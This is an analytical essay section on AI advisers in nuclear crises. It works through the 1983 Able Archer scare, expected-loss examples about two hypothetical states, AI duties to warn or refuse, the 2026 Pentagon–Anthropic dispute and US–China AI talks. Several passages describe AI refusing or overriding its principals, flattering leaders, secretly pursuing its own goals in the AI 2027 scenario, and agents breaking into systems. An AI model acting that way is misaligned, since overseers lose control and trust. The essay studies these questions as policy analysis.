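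### Leaders who ignore a sound warning

American intelligence made the opposite mistake from the KGB's. In estimates from May and August 1984, analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and treated their statements to the contrary as propaganda. In June, the national intelligence officer responsible for warning sent evidence of something more serious to the head of the CIA, who forwarded it to President Reagan, but the official position did not change. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether the "huffing and puffing" was part of their propaganda.

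The Advisory Board thought the analysts had been wrong, but it mainly criticized them for defending a single strong conclusion and explaining away the facts that did not fit. It wanted estimates to set out each plausible explanation, the probability that it was true, and the risk to the country if the government wrongly rejected it.

Suppose that analysts in 1984 had put the chance that Soviet fear was genuine at only 20 per cent. If the Americans dismissed a genuine fear, they might stumble into a war, a loss of 100. If they took propaganda seriously, they would make needless changes to exercises and concessions in talks, a loss of 10. Dismissing the fear would then carry an expected loss of 20, and taking it seriously a loss of 8. On these numbers, the Americans should take the fear seriously whenever the chance that it was genuine exceeded about 9 per cent, even if the analysts thought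 it was probably propaganda.

The same method could have justified RYaN. If Moscow saw a 5 per cent chance of an American attack, and put the loss from missing it at 100 and the loss from a needless alert at 2, it should have gone on alert. But an alert might itself frighten the Americans, which would make a needless one more harmful. If that raised the loss to 10, Moscow would lose 9.5 on average by going on alert and 5 by waiting. An adviser that understood the security dilemma would include this added harm, which the KGB left out of its questions.

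A machine can set out several explanations and their risks in seconds, but this helps only if policymakers want them. The Board concluded that estimates would improve only if policymakers insisted. Pruet and colleagues' interviews suggest that leaders today may disregard AI in particular. One expert said that officials have a "visceral belief gap" about the technology rather than a lack of information. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, argued that AI's military effect would depend mainly on whether institutions could absorb it. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add. If an AI correctly told Orland's president that Vesk was frightened by her missiles, similar doubts about AI might add to her natural reluctance to accept blame.

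Acting on a sound warning can also be a mistake. During Able Archer an American general, Leonard Perroots, learned that Soviet forces had gone on an unusual alert, and did nothing. The warning was accurate, but an American alert might have confirmed Soviet fears. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but from instinct, because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean. Good advice would have included the possibility that the Soviets were afraid, as well as the fact that they were arming.

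### Military advice and human control in 2026

Armed forces have begun to use language models for this kind of work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid on Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and that this use led to a public standoff between the company and the Pentagon. xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems.

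A model can be used in an operation without having influenced the decision to launch it. Payne told Axios that nobody was giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models were already advising human strategists and shaping their discussions. Elbaum and Panter describe applications under development to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. In their example, a staff officer at the American command in Europe gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it to suggest ways to deter Russia. The officer already assumes that Russia needs deterring, much as Moscow assumed an attack in its questions to London.

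Keay argues in the RUSI article that refusing to use AI for analysis would also be risky, because nuclear strategy is based on a handful of crises and simulations would let analysts test their assumptions against many more. He adds that human judgement must remain central. His idea of mapping the paths a crisis could take is close to what the Advisory Board asked for. Having a lot of data does not guarantee such a map, since RYaN's 40,000 facts all served one theory of how wars start.

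The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, but the other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have not. Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive.

The Soviet Union of 1983 would have kept a promise to leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans. Its missiles needed codes that only the top leadership could release, and probably no more than three people could authorise a launch. In an emergency, the general secretary might have had to decide alone, with perhaps ten minutes to do it. In November 1983 the general secretary was Andropov, who was seriously ill with kidney disease. He would have been in control, but his information about American intentions would have come from an organisation that he had told to look for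 an attack.

The promises also cover only nuclear use. A government could keep them while its AI recommended raising the alert, moving warheads to airfields or bombing a rival's radar with conventional weapons, and any of these might convince the rival that an attack was coming. The promises also set no minimum time for the human to decide, and they don't require that she see any evidence the machine hasn't processed. Governments could promise, for example, that a president will always hear an assessment that analysts have prepared without AI. Other states would struggle to check this, because nobody outside the room can see whether she heard it.

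## Whether AI should answer to more than one state

A promise that humans will decide on war does not stop those humans from starting one. If Orland's president is frightened enough to order an attack, an obedient AI will help her carry it out, and Vesk knows this. Some researchers have therefore asked whether a government's AI should have obligations to anyone besides that government.

The strike game offers a way to compare answers to this question. Suppose Orland's AI estimates a 60 per cent chance that Vesk is about to attack, above the strike threshold of 50, and the president orders a preemptive strike. The AI might warn her and then comply, refuse if the strike is unlawful, weigh Vesk's losses as well as Orland's, or enforce a treaty that both states built it to protect. A design helps only if Vesk can find out about it beforehand, and it lasts only if Orland's government doesn't replace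 it with an obedient system. A refusal stops the attack only if nobody can launch the weapons without the AI. If the AI only advises, the president can give the order to her generals instead.

### A duty to warn

The smallest change would leave the AI obedient but require it to tell the president, before any attack, that Vesk may be acting from fear. An AI that is obedient in Christiano's sense would usually do this anyway, because she would want to know. The requirement matters when her staff have told the AI not to raise doubts, or when it has learned to flatter her. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni treat consulting the principal as a safeguard against unwanted wars, but in this case the principal ordered the attack herself.

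The most useful warning would be about something she could still check. Suppose a phone call or another satellite pass could show for certain whether Vesk was about to attack, and she would strike only if it was. If she strikes at once, Orland loses 56 on average. If she checks first, it loses an average of 48 plus 12 times the chance that an attack, if one is coming, lands during the check. She should therefore check first unless that chance is above two in three.

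Vesk gains little from this duty to warn, because it can't hear the warning and knows that Orland's AI will carry out the order in the end. Orland would probably keep such a system because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. The system is more likely to fail because the AI attaches the same warning to every order and the president stops reading it.

### Refusing unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents working for governments should be loyal only within the law. "AI henchmen", by contrast, would break the law for their principal whenever they expected to get away with it. The authors worry mainly about tyranny at home. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, but AI henchmen would not. They want AI to have a duty similar to that of American soldiers, who must disobey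 some unlawful orders, even from the president. They would start with the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and do not insist on perfect obedience to every statute.

The strike on Vesk might be lawful. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may act before it is attacked. Many accept a strike against an imminent attack, but few accept a war to stop a rival from growing stronger. A law-following AI might therefore refuse to start a preventive war and still launch a preemptive strike. At 60 per cent, its decision would depend on what "imminent" means, and a frightened government tends to collect evidence that an attack is imminent, as the KGB did.

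Orland's president might also claim the right to say what the law is. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law could require AI to reject them. They consider having the AI predict how a court would rule, but point out that many rules binding the executive are unlikely to reach a court. Rules on starting wars are often among them. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), many laws also depend on concepts, such as intent, that do not carry over easily to AI.

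A clear rule could still do a lot of good. In the strike game, war is the only possible outcome when 12 per cent of governments are greedy, because their presence frightens all the others into striking. Suppose the law forbids a first strike unless the chance of being attacked is above 80 per cent, and the AI in every security-seeking state enforces this. Then it becomes possible that only the greedy governments attack, because the chance of being attacked would be 12 per cent and no other government could legally strike.

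This requires each state to know that the other is bound. If Vesk doesn't believe it, Vesk may attack out of fear while Orland holds back. On the original numbers, with a 60 per cent chance of attack, Orland loses only 4 more on average by waiting than by striking. But if striking first cut the loss in an exchange from 80 to 40, Orland would lose 60 on average by waiting and only 32 by striking. Restraint adds most to a state's expected losses when the first-strike advantage is largest, which is also when a frightened rival is most likely to attack.

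O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that agents could carry digital identification showing how well they did on tests of law-following, and that some chips might run only certified agents. These ideas suit a government regulating AI at home, but Vesk would have to trust Orland's examiners or put its own near Orland's military computers. A post in an earlier series by O'Keefe, also called *Law-Following AI*, discusses how lawless AI agents undermine stabilizing agreements. A treaty could give Vesk a rule worth checking, and in American law a ratified treaty is part of the law of the land. But governments can leave treaties, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

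The proposal is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to state a consensus. O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection is that governments might adopt AI too slowly if they first had to show that it followed the law. A government in an arms race would be especially worried about this delay.

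### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department had to decide whether to keep Claude, an AI whose maker, Anthropic, would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use any technology it acquired for any lawful purpose. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that the Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

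On 27 February the Trump administration barred federal contractors from using Claude. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found the designation unlawful because it punished Anthropic for criticising the government. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)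 reports that the majority held the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped a president from ordering a preemptive strike, so this is only indirect evidence about the strike game. It suggests that a government that expects refusals will look for another supplier, and Judge Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon, agreed that it is free to do so. But replacing a useful system takes time. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a *Washington Post* report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran a month after the ban. Judge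 Lin also noted that the government had continued to discuss sensitive work with a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. A government may accept limits for a while if the system is much better than the alternatives.

The Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. A law-following AI that refused only unlawful orders would meet that demand on paper. The dispute would then be about whose reading of the law the AI followed.

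### Counting the other side's losses

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, which is roughly what obedience means here. They call it socially aligned if it pursues society's goals and takes account of everybody it affects. Society can mean a company, a country or the whole world. They warn that alignment with one country may not be enough, because countries compete, especially over military power.

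Suppose Orland's AI counts a loss in Vesk as heavily as a loss in Orland. The two states together lose 120 if only one strikes, 160 if both strike, and nothing if both wait. The AI will therefore refuse the president's order to strike however likely an attack seems. With these numbers, even a modest concern for foreigners can make a large difference. If the AI gave losses in Vesk a tenth of the weight of losses in Orland, the probability of attack above which it would recommend striking first would rise from 50 to 68 per cent. At a weight of a third, it would never recommend striking first.

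But the same concern might also stop the AI from retaliating after an attack, since retaliation would add to the two countries' losses without undoing any of them. If Vesk expected this, it would have less to lose from a surprise attack, so its own strike threshold would fall and fear could more easily lead it to attack. A cleverer AI with the same concern would want Vesk to believe that it would retaliate, but would still have reason to hold back after an attack.

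Korinek and Balwit would hold AI to the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. They do not claim that an AI could simply add up what everyone wants, and they cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of outcomes works in general unless one person dictates the result. They expect a larger group to agree on fewer choices. Their examples of worldwide agreement include avoiding human extinction and keeping humans involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons. Nearly everyone would probably agree that Orland and Vesk should not fight a nuclear war, but people would disagree about whether Orland may bomb Vesk's airfields tonight to prevent one.

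An AI that acts on everyone's behalf could wrongly conclude that a short war now would save lives later, and start one its president did not want. Korinek and Balwit warn that a supposed altruist who misreads society's preferences becomes a dictator.

Vesk would find it hard to verify that Orland's AI gave Vesk's people a weight of a third and not zero, since the difference might show only in a crisis. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. A government can do that inside its own country, but no authority above Orland and Vesk could enforce such norms on both. Orland's generals would also have little reason to keep an AI that might not fire back.

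### One AI for both states

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger classify cases by whether one or several principals instruct one or several AI systems. Orland and Vesk, each with its own AI, are two principals with two systems. They could instead share a single AI that neither controls alone. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China build a common AI to enforce a treaty between them.

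If the treaty forbids first strikes, the shared AI refuses the president's order. Its designers would have to decide in advance whether it should also tell Vesk about the order. A policy of telling Vesk would deter presidents from trying, but it would also mean telling a frightened state during a crisis that its rival had just tried to attack. Vesk might then strike before Orland's generals found a way around the machine.

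Vesk could verify more about this AI than about any system Orland built alone, because Vesk's own engineers would have helped build it. Vesk would still have to worry that Orland kept an obedient AI elsewhere. Fujimoto and Benz explain why a hidden AI is harder to rule out than a hidden missile force. Nuclear weapons need large facilities, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories and computing clusters. Private companies lead its development, and it changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finished it. Even nuclear arms control, where compliance is easier to check, is in trouble. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

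Two honest governments could also fall out over a shared AI because they disagree about the future. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed in 2017 that if two principals with different beliefs want an agreement that can't be improved for one without making the other worse off, their AI should gradually favour whichever principal predicts events better. Suppose the AI starts by giving both states equal weight, and Orland thinks a border clash next year is 60 per cent likely while Vesk thinks it is 20 per cent likely. If the clash happens, the AI should give Orland's interests three times the weight of Vesk's from then on. If it doesn't, Vesk's interests should count for twice as much as Orland's. Each state would accept these terms beforehand because it trusts its own forecast, but whichever state lost influence would then have good reason to abandon the AI.

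If Orland switched off the shared AI, Vesk would probably notice and have some warning, as it would if Orland rebuilt scrapped missiles. *AI 2027* describes a greater danger that neither government sees. In one of its two endings, the American and Chinese systems that design the common AI secretly have goals of their own, and the AI serves those goals instead of the treaty.

### The case for keeping AI obedient

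Defenders of obedience can answer that an AI able to stop a president would also be making decisions about war. A president who orders a disastrous strike can lose office or go on trial, but if the AI wrongly blocked an order while Vesk's missiles were on their way, voters could not remove it and no court could sensibly punish it.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that governments have stayed within the law partly because subordinates could refuse orders, and because those who carried out criminal ones risked prison. An obedient AI has no fear of prison, so replacing officials with it would remove one of the restraints that made leaders accountable. This is at least as good a reason to keep human officers between the order and the weapon as it is to give AI a veto. Human officers refuse individually, whereas every copy of a model might refuse at once, so an enemy that found a way to trigger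 the refusals could disarm a whole country. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single judge could change how all law-following AI behaved, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should settle such questions.

The defenders' hardest argument to answer is that the governments most willing to limit their AI are security seekers, who would have misused it least. A greedy government has good reason to choose an obedient AI, or to remove the limits from one that has them. One-sided limits therefore give a rival some reassurance but do not protect the government that accepts them. This is a strong objection to an AI that would not retaliate, but a much weaker one to an AI that would only refuse to start a preventive war, since a state can give up such wars and still defend itself.

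### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have chosen a more cautious approach, in which each government keeps its own AI and they talk about accidents. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start government talks on AI. At a Washington summit in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two sides do not even use the same name for the subject. Washington calls it "super intelligence". Beijing said it respected this wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but still calls it artificial intelligence.

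The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, it also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In recent incidents, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

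In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China dialogue on AI was under way. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, from UA.News, reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen around a summit of Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November.

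None of this makes either country's AI answer to the other country, and it would not stop a president who had decided to strike. It could help earlier in a crisis, by letting a government say quickly that something was an accident. In Payne's simulations, no model told its rival about an accident. Suppose Vesk finds an agent from Orland in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Orland would report 90 per cent of accidents, and would falsely claim an accident in half of its attacks, a message from Orland claiming an accident should lower Vesk's estimate of the chance that this was an attack from 50 to 36 per cent. Silence should raise it to 83 per cent.

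Orland might also be silent because its government does not know the agent has escaped. Triolo says both countries would first have to make their leading AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which ones to pass on.
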